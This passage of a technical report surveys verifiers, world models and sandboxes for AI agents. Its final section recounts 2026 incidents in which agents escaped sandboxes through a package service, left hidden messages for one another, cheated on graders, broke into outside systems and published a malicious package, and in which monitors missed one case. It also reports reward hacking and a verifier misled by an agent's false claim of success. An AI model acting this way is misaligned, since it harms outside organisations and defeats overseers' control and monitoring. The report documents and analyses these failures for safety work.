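Both verifiers improved quickly with the first few patches and then levelled off, for different reasons. The test-based verifier levelled off because its tests often couldn't separate a correct patch from a wrong one. If two patches pass nine of ten tests, they get the same score, even if only one fixes the bug. For most problems, fewer than 20 percent of the new tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, so even the unrepaired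 program passed. Others contained mistakes that made the correct solution fail. On a small share of problems, up to 10 percent of the tests were "toxic", meaning they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

The model rarely produced ties because its score can take any value between 0 and 1, but it relied too much on the agent's account of its own work. A version trained to see only the final patch made choices that solved 37.6 percent of problems, compared with 42.8 percent for the original. In one failed attempt, the passages the model attended to most included the agent's announcement that the fix worked, so a confidently wrong agent can mislead such a verifier.

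The drop to 37.6 percent has another possible explanation. The full record of an attempt contains the agent's reasoning and the output of every command it ran. The verifier ran nothing itself, but it could read the results of tests the agent had run in its container. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from real execution feedback, which wouldn't exist for a refund that no one had tried.

The combined method used each verifier where the other was weak. The model kept only its highest-rated patches, the tests ranked those, and the model's score broke ties. Adding tests also improved the result more than adding patches. Going from 16 patches to 21 raised it from 47.6 to 48.4 percent, whereas running the test-writing agent five more times raised it to 49.3 percent.

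A verifier can choose patches well without seeing the agent's reasoning or command output. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the software and write a checklist for each bug, including which files a fix should touch and which edge cases it must handle. GPT-5 then marked each patch against the checklist. With 16 patches per problem from a Qwen model, choosing by checklist solved 54.2 percent of the problems, compared with 49.0 percent when choosing by running tests that Claude had written. A prediction can therefore beat an observation if the observation comes from poor tests. The official tests would have picked a correct patch for 65.6 percent of the problems.

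### Predicting a test report

A verifier can also predict each test's result before it gives a verdict. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads a patch and the tests, reasons about how the code would behave, and writes a simulated test report ending in a pass or a fail. The harness collects three reports per patch and picks the patch with the most passes.

Choosing among eight candidates this way raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved from 55.0 to 68.2 percent. Two older verifiers that gave only a YES/NO score reached 59.4 and 59.6 percent with the same candidates. Reasoning before the verdict seems to help, because it raised the model's accuracy from 58 to 71 percent in a separate comparison.

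However, that comparison with the older verifiers is uneven. Sun and colleagues gave their model the hidden tests that the benchmark uses to judge patches, along with the reference solution written by the software's own developers. An unfixed bug has no reference solution. The result shows that a model can often predict whether a patch would pass known tests when it has a correct patch to compare, but it doesn't show how well the model would choose among patches for a new bug. Even with this help, the larger of the two versions agreed with the real test results only 77 percent of the time, and 22 percent of the patches it approved failed the tests.

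Sun and colleagues also trained a companion world model to predict the output of individual commands while the agent works.

### Calibration

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If a harness must decide whether to send a refund at all, the scores also need to indicate how likely an attempt is to succeed. A verifier is *calibrated* if attempts it scores at 0.9 succeed about 90 percent of the time.

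Suppose a wrong refund costs four times what a correct one is worth. Sending a refund is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is correct exceeds 80 percent. A score of 0.9 is high enough if the verifier is calibrated. But if drafts with that score are correct only 60 percent of the time, the harness will lose money by sending them, even though their scores exceed the threshold.

Shum and colleagues show that a verifier's success at best-of-n is a poor guide to its calibration. Two of their early verifiers improved an agent's results by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. But one had about a third of the other's *expected calibration error*, the average difference between a verifier's scores and the actual success rates. It was also better at separating successes from failures across all attempts. When they used each verifier's scores as the reward for training an agent, the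 agent improved steadily with the better-calibrated verifier, but training with the other collapsed.

The final verifier, SWE-RM, had a calibration error of about 0.05, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 for the SWE-Gym verifier on the same attempts. Choosing among 32 attempts, it raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified from 51.6 to 62.0 percent and Qwen3-Coder-Max's from 67.0 to 74.6 percent. More training data greatly improved calibration; a version trained on only 500 examples had an error of 0.48. The verifier also chose better when it could read longer records. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, it could score only one attempt in eight, and the attempts it chose solved 67.4 percent of the problems, compared with 74.4 percent at 256,000 tokens.

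The scores of selected attempts can be inaccurate even when the average error is small. Shum and colleagues measured calibration over all the attempts, most of which best-of-n would discard. If all 32 attempts at a problem are wrong, best-of-n still selects the one with the highest score. Attempts that score 0.8 may be correct 80 percent of the time overall, because most of them come from easy problems, but much less often when they are the ones selected on hard problems.

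Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that the winner's curse can be arbitrarily large even with an accurate, well-calibrated model. They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, designing the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. They applied a standard method, which uses a predictive model both to choose the assignments and to estimate their benefit. It estimated employment gains of about 60 percent.

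Halving the score corrects for random error, but this problem comes from systematic error. A model that is accurate for the decisions people used to make can be wrong about the unusual ones an optimizer selects. A second model trained on separate data from the same source won't catch the error if it has the same bias. For example, two verifiers trained on different halves of a shop's records could both make the mistake described earlier and approve a full refund for a customer who has kept the goods.

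### The gap between the verifier's choice and pass@k

Pass@k is the score that best-of-n would reach if the verifier always picked a correct attempt when there was one. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how far best-of-n fell short of pass@k for a stronger agent, testing four open verifiers on 32 attempts per problem. The table shows their best result beside those from the two other studies that report all three figures. All results are on SWE-bench Verified.

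| Study | Candidates | Single attempt | Best verifier's choice | Correct candidate present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% |
| Ludwig and colleagues | 32 | 60.1% | 64.6% | 79.8% |

The best verifiers fall 11 to 15 points short of pass@k. In all three studies, when at least one candidate is correct, they pick a correct one about four times in five. A random pick would often succeed too, because a strong agent's pool contains many correct candidates. For the agent that Ludwig and colleagues tested, a random pick from a pool with at least one correct patch would succeed about 75 percent of the time, and the best verifier succeeded 81 percent of the time. It achieved less than a quarter of the possible gain over random picking, while the verifiers in the other two studies achieved a little more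 than half. The 64.6 percent may also be slightly inflated, since it is the highest of four verifiers' scores and the curse applies to choosing a verifier too.

The gap widens with more candidates. With extra attempts, more problems get at least one correct patch, but the added problems are often hard ones where the verifier has to find a rare correct patch among many plausible failures. SWE-RM's gains of 8 to 10 points with 32 candidates suggest that better training can close part of the gap, although Shum and colleagues don't report pass@32 for comparison.

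If the harness in the study by Ludwig and colleagues had put every chosen patch into a live product, it would have deployed a wrong patch for 35 percent of the problems. For 15 percent, the verifier chose a wrong patch even though a correct one was available. For the other 20 percent, all 32 patches were wrong, so even a perfect ranking would not have helped. In those cases, the harness could avoid failure only by rejecting every candidate, which depends on the highest score being accurate.

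## Executing candidate actions compared with simulating them

A verifier can often judge a refund request from its text, because the request includes the charge and the amount. A web agent's actions contain much less information. "Click element 42" could open a product page or place an order, and the agent may not know which until the next page loads. The harness can click to find out, or have a language model describe the page that would probably appear. Researchers built both kinds of web agent in 2024 and ran them on the same tasks, so observed and predicted outcomes can be compared unusually directly.

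### Tree search with real clicks

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer et al., 2024) presents an agent that explores several branching sequences of actions before it commits to one. The agent works in VisualWebArena, a benchmark of working copies of a shop, a classified-ads site and a forum. The copies are sandboxes, so the harness can click on anything and reset the site afterwards.

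1. The harness takes the most promising page from a waiting list, which at first contains only the current page.
2. GPT-4o reads the task and the screenshots so far, and judges whether the page completes the task (1 point), is on the way to completing it (0.5) or is a failure (0). The page's score is the average of 20 such judgments.
3. If the score is high enough, or the harness has already examined 20 pages, the search ends and the agent goes to the best page it has found.
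4. Otherwise the agent proposes up to five actions. The harness carries out each of them and adds the resulting pages to the waiting list.
5. The harness picks the next page from the list, resets the site, repeats the actions that lead to that page, and returns to step 2.

The reset is necessary because the browser's back button can lose text the agent has typed or its position on the page. The search extends at most five actions ahead.

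On all 910 tasks in the benchmark, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9 to 26.4 percent. The gain depended heavily on the quality of the scores. On a subset of 200 tasks, the agent solved 24.5 percent without search, 28.5 percent with one GPT-4o judgment per page and 37.0 percent with 20. When Koh and colleagues replaced these judgments with the benchmark's own success check, the agent solved 43.5 percent, so an agent can reach the right page and fail to recognise it.

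### WebDreamer

WebDreamer, the agent in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), still generates and scores candidate actions, but it replaces most of the clicks with descriptions of their predicted results. It repeats these steps.

1. The agent proposes several actions for the current page, and a further model call removes the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a language model describes what would change on the page.
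3. GPT-4o scores each description on the same scale of 1, 0.5 and 0. The harness averages the scores over several descriptions and judgments.
4. The harness carries out only the highest-scoring action.
5. The agent reads the real page that appears and starts again, until it decides to stop, runs out of steps or keeps repeating itself.

In the paper's illustration, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a search box. The description for "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the harness clicks that and never tries the other two.

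In *model predictive control*, an agent simulates candidate actions, executes one, observes the real result, and simulates again. Starting each new round of predictions from the real page limits the damage from a bad description of a simulated outcome.

### Both methods on the same tasks

Gu and colleagues tested both methods and a *reactive* agent, which acts without comparing candidates, on 233 VisualWebArena tasks. All three used GPT-4o. The ranges below span the averages for the three sites.

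| Agent | Tasks solved | Real steps per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6% | 3.4 to 5.1 | 68 to 88 seconds |
| Tree search with real clicks | 26.2% | 9.9 to 13.6 | 749 to 972 seconds |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 4.1 to 5.2 | 179 to 234 seconds |

Compared with the reactive agent, real search took about ten times as long and WebDreamer took two to three times as long. Real search solved about six more tasks than WebDreamer, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

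Real search could also look five actions ahead and abandon a bad path, while WebDreamer looked only one action ahead. When Koh and colleagues limited real search to one action ahead, with five candidates, success on the 200-task subset rose from 24.5 to 32.0 percent, a relative gain of 31 percent. WebDreamer's relative gain over the reactive agent was 34 percent. This comparison is rough because the tasks and baselines differed, but it suggests that a description was about as useful to GPT-4o as the real page when looking one step ahead. Real search's remaining advantage probably came from looking further ahead.

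These success rates are out of date because they come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current agents solve far more web tasks. Running real search on live sites still faces the same obstacle.

### Why real search stayed in the sandbox

Gu and colleagues also tested WebDreamer on live websites. It raised the success rate from 26.0 to 37.0 percent on 100 tasks from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, and from 20.2 to 25.0 percent on the 104 tasks of Mind2Web-Live. They could not run tree search there for comparison because visitors can't reset a live website.

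Suppose the refund agent used tree search in the live billing system, with three candidates: refund charge 1182, refund charge 1183, or refund both. The search would carry out all three to compare the results. It would also issue some refunds more than once, because the harness returns to an earlier branch by repeating the actions that led there. In a sandbox, the reset undoes the earlier actions before the harness repeats them.

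Koh and colleagues say that an agent in the real world would have to limit its search to actions that don't change a site irreversibly, which rules out actions such as placing an order. They suggest training a classifier to recognise destructive actions, writing rules that put certain pages off limits, or simulating with a world model. They add that the scoring step could include a constraint. But in their loop, the scorer evaluates a page only after the click that produced it, so it would have to give the checkout page a low score before the agent pressed the order button. A classifier would also have to classify an action before its result was known. Even a search that compares observed outcomes would then depend on predicting which actions are safe to try.

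WebDreamer avoids harm from the candidates it rejects, but it can still execute a harmful one. Its scorer rates candidates by their progress towards the task. The experiments measured success, steps and time, but not side effects.

Training a world model also requires actions executed on real web pages. GPT-4o could already describe websites well enough to serve as the world model, but Gu and colleagues wanted a cheaper one. They had a program visit web pages and click, type and select at random, while a second model described what changed after each action. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 3.1 million of these examples raised WebDreamer's score on VisualWebArena from 17.2 to 21.9 percent. The agent could then use predictions in place of live trials partly because another program had already carried out millions of trials, which is consistent with Campbell's account of shortcuts.

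### A placebo test for simulation

WebDreamer's success doesn't prove that its predictions were accurate. When Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the actions without any descriptions, most of the gain disappeared. But this test removed both the predictions and all the extra text about each candidate, so losing either could have caused the drop.

*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) used placebos to separate the two. The experiment used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. A planning program that knows where everything is can calculate the shortest solution from any point, so every decision has a known best answer. Chen and Chen collected 1,590 decisions with four candidate actions each, one of them impossible at that moment. A model read a note about each action and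 rated the action from 1 to 9. Only the notes changed between conditions. The table shows how often the top-rated action was a best one.

| Note attached to each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Its simulations, swapped between actions | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
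| The true outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The true outcomes raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points, but the models' own simulations made almost no difference. Swapping the notes between actions made the choices worse, so the models were using them, but the simulations contained little information that the models didn't already have.

Whether an action was possible at all mattered most. In one task, Llama had to examine a CD under a desk lamp. It was already at the garbage can where it had just seen the CD, and without notes it correctly preferred to pick the CD up. Its simulation of "go to the garbage can" then described arriving there and finding the CD. With this simulation as the note, the rating of the useless move rose from 6.82 to 7.47, above the 7.34 that picking up the CD had received without notes. In the game, the move produces only the message "Nothing happens", and with that true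 outcome as the note, its rating fell to 5.04.

Llama's simulations described 86 percent of the impossible actions as successful. The two larger models made this mistake only about a quarter of the time, but the impossible actions they caught were mostly ones they already ranked last. Simulations from a better-informed model did help, as Qwen's raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points. Llama's simulations lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points.

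The refund agent could have the same problem. If it fails to infer that refunding both charges makes the order free, its simulation of the double refund will probably omit this and predict a satisfied customer. A second model or the shop's actual refund policy might supply the missing fact.

### Why simulation still helped over whole games

Chen and Chen then had the two larger models play 134 complete games of at most 40 steps each. The agent proposed its own actions, and the harness carried out the highest-rated one.

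| Method | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive, no comparison of candidates | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Candidates rated without notes | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Notes recalling what the agent last saw at each destination | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| Notes with the model's own simulations | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Notes with the true outcomes | 88.8% | 77.6% |

For Qwen, simulation raised success from 81.3 to 90.3 percent, two more games than it won with the true outcomes. This seems to contradict the test on single decisions, but those decisions came early in a game, at step 3 in the median case, when there was little to remember. A whole game without notes took Qwen about 17 steps on average. By then, an action such as "go to shelf 4" means little unless the model searches its long record for what it saw there. Writing a simulation makes the model do that search and puts what it finds next to the action.

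The agent's movements support this explanation. With simulations, 32 percent of Qwen's moves returned to a place it had already visited, down from 39 percent without them. The recall notes, which contain no predictions, produced two thirds of the improvement in success. They didn't help in the single decisions, as one would expect if there was little to recall.

Simulations also drew on the model's general knowledge of where people keep things. When Qwen followed a simulation that placed the target object somewhere new, it found the object there 32 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for first visits without notes. A guess that doubles the chance of success is useful, even if it is usually wrong, when the agent can look somewhere else afterwards. It would be much less useful when a mistake is harder to correct, such as when choosing which customer to refund.

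With Gemma, simulation added 6.0 points compared with rating the actions alone, but the agent still did no better than when it took its first choice. Chen and Chen ran each condition once, in one predictable text environment, and looked only one step ahead. They didn't repeat the placebo test on websites, so reminders and general knowledge are a plausible but unproven explanation for WebDreamer's improvement.

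If reminders account for much of the benefit, a harness could provide some of them directly. Before the refund agent chooses its next action, the harness could show it the billing log's entry for each charge. Adding a line such as "charge 1182: refunded at 10:14" takes less compute than a simulation and doesn't depend on the model's memory.

### How errors build up with depth

To look several steps ahead, a world model must make predictions from its own earlier predictions, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) give the probability that a simulation of *t* steps is entirely correct as (1 − ε)^*t*, where ε is the error rate per step and errors are assumed to be independent.

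| Correct at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

The best models are in the top row, at least in simple environments. A survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, reports per-step accuracy of about 99 percent in structured text environments such as ALFWorld for models trained on tens of thousands of recorded episodes. The models in the placebo test had no such training, and a trained simulator might well have given them new information.

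Real software is harder to predict. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed three models a screen and an action from web and desktop tasks, then asked which of two screens came next. The models were right 77 to 86 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. They did much worse at planning whole procedures. Only 50 to 65 percent of each model's plans matched the correct procedure for the software, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was one of the three models and gave its own plans the highest score. When the models were given tutorials, the figures rose to between 85 and 95 percent. Some of that improvement comes from the test's design, because the correct procedures also came from tutorials, but it suggests that the models often lacked facts about the particular program.

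The formula treats every error as fatal, which is too strict. A simulated web page with the wrong advertisement may still lead to the right choice. The formula can also be too optimistic, because an early error gives the model a false starting point and makes later errors more likely.

Looking further ahead helped real search but hurt WebDreamer. With five candidates per page, real search's success rate on the 200-task subset rose from 32.0 percent when looking one action ahead to 35.0 percent at two, 35.5 percent at three and 37.0 percent at five. Each further action started from a real page. WebDreamer did best when looking one action ahead, and its lead over the reactive agent was smaller at two and three. Gu and colleagues traced this to the imagined follow-up actions. The model tended to choose whatever action would complete the task, even if the page it had just described did not offer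 it. All the candidates then seemed to lead to success, so the scorer could no longer tell them apart.

Searching deeper also means comparing more plans, which strengthens the optimizer's curse. Five options at each of three steps make 125 possible sequences.

### World models written as code

A program that correctly encodes an environment's rules can avoid the build-up of errors because it applies the rules the same way at every step. Schwoebel and colleagues had a language model turn the written rules of three small simulated worlds into programs. The programs reproduced all 24 of the 20-step test runs exactly, while the language model reproduced none when it predicted each step itself from the same rules.

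They then tested whether this helped an agent plan in a simplified software project, where it earns points for shipping features and loses points for bugs and messy code. The agent scored 7.5 when it used the program to look three steps ahead, the same as when it planned with the true rules. A fixed rule that reacts to the current state scored 5.0, and random choices averaged 3.8. The agent scored 0.0 when it used the language model as the simulator, which was worse than not planning.

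That zero may partly reflect formatting errors, because the harness treated an action as having no effect whenever the language model's reply wasn't in a readable format. The run did not record how often this happened. Schwoebel and colleagues argue that the conclusion holds either way, since planning with the unreliable simulator was worse than not planning. But formatting errors are much easier to fix than wrong predictions, so the cause matters to anyone deciding whether to use such a simulator. The language model also looked only two steps ahead, because planning each episode took 86 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the program. The model was small enough to run on a laptop, so a current frontier model would probably do better.

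Programs can also be wrong. In this work, "verified" means that a program runs without breaking certain declared conditions, such as a quantity never becoming negative, but its rules may still be wrong. When an even smaller model wrote the code, the checks accepted every program, although none was entirely correct. Accuracy also fell as the number of interacting rules in a world increased. The programs got every test prediction right with four rules, 53 percent with eight, and only 15 percent with sixteen. A wrong program makes the same mistake every time, so running the simulation again won't reveal it.

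A program could simulate parts of the refund task well. The payment company's rules determine how much of a charge remains after a refund, so a few lines of code could show that refunding both charges leaves no payment for the order. But the program couldn't predict from those rules whether the customer would agree to pay again.

### When other people act too

ALFWorld and the software project change only when the agent acts, but in a shop, a colleague might refund the charge while the agent is comparing plans.

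*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with the board game Diplomacy. Seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, then reveal them at the same time. Fixed rules decide the result, so a program can check any prediction.

A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 320,000 recorded turns, predicted the entire next board correctly 93.8 percent of the time when given every player's orders, and 24.4 percent of the time when given only one player's. Training on 16 times as much data had raised the first figure by 29 percentage points and the second by less than 4. The model had largely learned the game's rules but not how to predict what the other players would do.

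Ni and colleagues then tested whether plans that work in a simulation also work in the game. A program trained on human games chose the orders, and a plan succeeded if the player had at least as many supply centres (the territories that decide the game) after ten phases as at the start. Playing in the real game, the program succeeded 65.0 percent of the time. When it played on boards that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicted from that player's orders alone, it appeared to succeed 83.6 percent of the time, but the same orders succeeded only 39.8 percent of the time when replayed in the real game.

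The drop in the replay is larger than it would be for an agent like WebDreamer, because the program had to follow ten phases of orders without looking at the real board, and any order that had become illegal was void. An agent that looked again after each turn could have adapted. These restrictions don't explain the overconfidence as easily. When GPT-6 Sol knew the other players' orders, plans succeeded 41.0 percent of the time in the simulation and 41.4 percent in the replay. Most plans still failed, but the simulation no longer overstated their success.

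Missing information about other people also makes it harder to compare actions. Ni and colleagues changed one player's orders and had the models predict the board before and after the change. In cases where the change made no difference in the real game, the 8-billion-parameter model, trained on only 20,000 examples for this test, still predicted a different board 59.6 percent of the time. When the model was given the other players' orders, this fell to 29.4 percent. Without those orders, the model may predict different opponent behavior for each candidate action, so a difference caused by the opponents can look like an effect of the action. Similarly, one simulated refund could seem better than another only because the model predicted a more patient customer.

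A model with 1.7 billion parameters had to choose among several sets of orders in a game. When it was told what the other players would do, it chose nearly as well from ten candidates as the game's rules engine. Without that information, its choices gained the player almost nothing. As the number of candidates grew, the predicted gain for the set it chose kept rising, but the actual gain did not.

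Other people's actions matter less when the agent's own action largely settles the result. In the same study's tests on Polymarket, a betting market, knowing other traders' orders improved a model's price predictions by about 22 points when the agent did nothing, but by only about one point when the agent placed a large order. A payment company's response to a refund request is probably closer to the large-order case, and a customer's response to an email is probably closer to the case where the agent did nothing.

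### Agents that can choose when to simulate

In WebDreamer, the harness simulates every candidate whether or not the agent asks for it. A developer could instead offer simulation as a tool and let the agent decide when to use it. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, using nine models that can read images on navigation, robot manipulation and two puzzle games. For these tasks, the tool, which the paper calls a world model, was an exact copy of the environment in which the agent could try an action, so its results were always correct. This report calls such a copy a sandbox.

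With the tool, average success fell by 4 to 8 points for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by 1 or 2 points for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. GPT-5's best result came in a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling in, where its success rose from 77 to 89 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the tool in only 7 percent of tasks, while Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all of them and had the largest drop in success.

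Agents often got stuck in loops, simulating and replanning without making progress, or misread the simulation's results. Those that simulated more often tended to fail more often. That could be because harder tasks prompt more simulation, but average performance also fell on every task when Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting. The test's design may be part of the problem, because in the algorithm they describe, a simulated action uses up a turn just as a real one does, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer turns left for the task. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and none are from Anthropic or Google.

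In the placebo test, the harness obtained the outcome of every candidate action and had the model rate each one, and true outcomes improved every model's decisions. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, the agent itself had to decide what to simulate, interpret the result and act on it. The two studies used different models and tasks, but they suggest that a developer with an accurate simulator should have the harness run the comparison instead of leaving it to the agent.

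## Sandboxes, snapshots and undo

An exact copy of the environment, like the one Qian and colleagues gave their agents, is easy to make for a puzzle game. A shop's billing system is harder to copy because it involves a payment company's systems and customers who read email. A sandbox therefore usually contains copies of the parts the developer controls and stand-ins for the rest.

### How a trial run works

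For the refund task, the harness copies the billing database, including charges 1182 and 1183, to a separate machine. A small program replaces the payment company and records refund requests without moving money. A dummy mail server stores emails instead of delivering them. The agent makes several attempts, and the harness restores the copy before each one. If two attempts refund both charges, one omits the email and one does everything correctly, the harness discards the three failed attempts and carries out the correct one in the live system.

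To keep failures harmless, the harness has to ensure that the agent writes only to the copy, that its requests reach only the stand-ins, and that any keys it holds don't work on live systems. Keys are easy to overlook because a key is just a short piece of text in a file. The PocketOS agent was working in a test version of the software when it found a token that worked on the live data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the sandboxes in which the company trains and tests its agents. They are isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation. They restrict which code can run and whether it can affect anything outside the sandbox. Most agents are also supposed to be isolated from one another. For some tasks the sandboxes have no internet access, but agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI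 let them fetch it through a package service, a program on its own network that downloaded software from the internet for them.

### Snapshots and forks

A *snapshot* records a system's state at one moment so that the harness can return to it. A *fork* starts several running copies from the same snapshot, which lets attempts run in parallel. Every attempt starts from the same state, an assumption of pass@k that live retries can't guarantee. The copies can share data that none of them has changed, so ten copies of a large database needn't take ten times the space.

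Snapshots can also protect a live system. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent can only suggest actions, while a separate program, the engine, checks them and carries them out. Before a destructive action, a part of the engine called Chronicle saves the state that the action would destroy. If the check wrongly approves deleting a settings file, the operator can restore the file.

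Chronicle runs outside the agent's process because an agent that can delete data might also delete the snapshot. Crane complained of a similar risk at Railway, which he said kept PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the data. The main experiment in *PARALLAX* tested how well the checks prevented harmful actions, not recovery from them. The checks blocked 98.9 percent of 280 simulated attacks. A snapshot also covers only what the engine can restore, which includes the shop's files but not the payment company's accounts.

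### Success in the copy is a prediction

The stand-in for the payment company might accept every refund, while the real company refuses to refund charge 1183 because the customer has already disputed it with a bank. Running fifty attempts instead of five won't reveal the problem, since all fifty use the same stand-in.

A sandbox used for selection is a verifier, and an attempt that passes there but fails in the live system is a false positive. To prevent false positives, the sandbox needs to reproduce the real services' delays and errors as well as their data. For example, checking the Sent folder before resending an email looks safe in a sandbox where the folder updates instantly, but the same policy sends duplicates when the live folder lags by two minutes.

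An agent can also succeed in a sandbox by doing something that would be useless outside it. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software package. The agent found a way to obtain the original, submitted it, and received a high reward. That submission would not have helped a customer who needed a new version of the package.

### The containment incidents of 2026

Many tasks require a sandbox with some outside connections, but an agent's actions could affect outside systems through any of them. In July 2026, three organisations discovered that agents they were testing had acted on real systems elsewhere. The tests all measured hacking ability, typically by having the agent break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do.

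OpenAI (2026) disclosed its incident on July 21, and Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, covers the institute's own tests.

| Tester | Internet access during the tests | What the agents reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, apart from the package service | Dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data; four accounts on other services; one of OpenAI's own research clusters |
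| Anthropic | Supposed to be blocked, but open by mistake | Systems at several outside organisations, including a security company's database |
| AISI | Open on purpose | A public software project and its maintainers, among others |

OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service, which had its own internet connection. They were looking for answers to a test called ExploitGym and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform.

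In May, agents in training runs had begun using the package service to leave messages for one another. Later that month, an internal team saw some of these messages and some forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage of the service, but the staff handling the response didn't know how significant the messages were. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but all of them could reach the same service, so a discovery left there remained available to agents in other sandboxes.

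OpenAI attributes the behaviour to four patterns: cheating on tasks, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. The persistence fits the earlier point that retry loops are riskiest on tasks an agent rarely solves. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

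Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. Some had read online that the test's grader also checked how an agent had found the flag, and agents kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include it, so the agents had wrongly predicted what the grader would accept, and the extra break-ins didn't raise their scores.

OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning didn't cover these tests. The company later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a follow-up test, using the public ChatGPT product's harness and instructions could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

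OpenAI withdrew the internal model behind most of the activity and paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. The company is also building more isolated sandboxes, designed so that one compromised service isn't enough to give an agent internet access. New training rewards agents for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

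Anthropic's agents didn't have to break out. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, the connection was open. In a review of 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
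- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into another company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It later revised that judgment, acknowledging that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model's behaviour barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research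 model had stopped by itself in the original incident, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck.

The company now blames biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Both explanations can be true, because an open connection made the harm possible and a more careful model would have stopped sooner. But only the isolation could have been checked before the tests began, for instance by trying to reach an outside address from the sandbox.

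Anthropic also found an incident from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, that its first review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity. The company had stopped its hacking tests in July, when it found the first suspicious records. It has since added monitoring and requirements for testing partners, and given METR access for an independent investigation.

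To compare newer models, Anthropic built a simulated version of such a test, with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world. In its replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. Tests in a copy can only predict how a model will behave in the live system.

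Monitors can make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Jain and colleagues trained a verifier for software patches that similarly relied too much on the agent's account of its own work.

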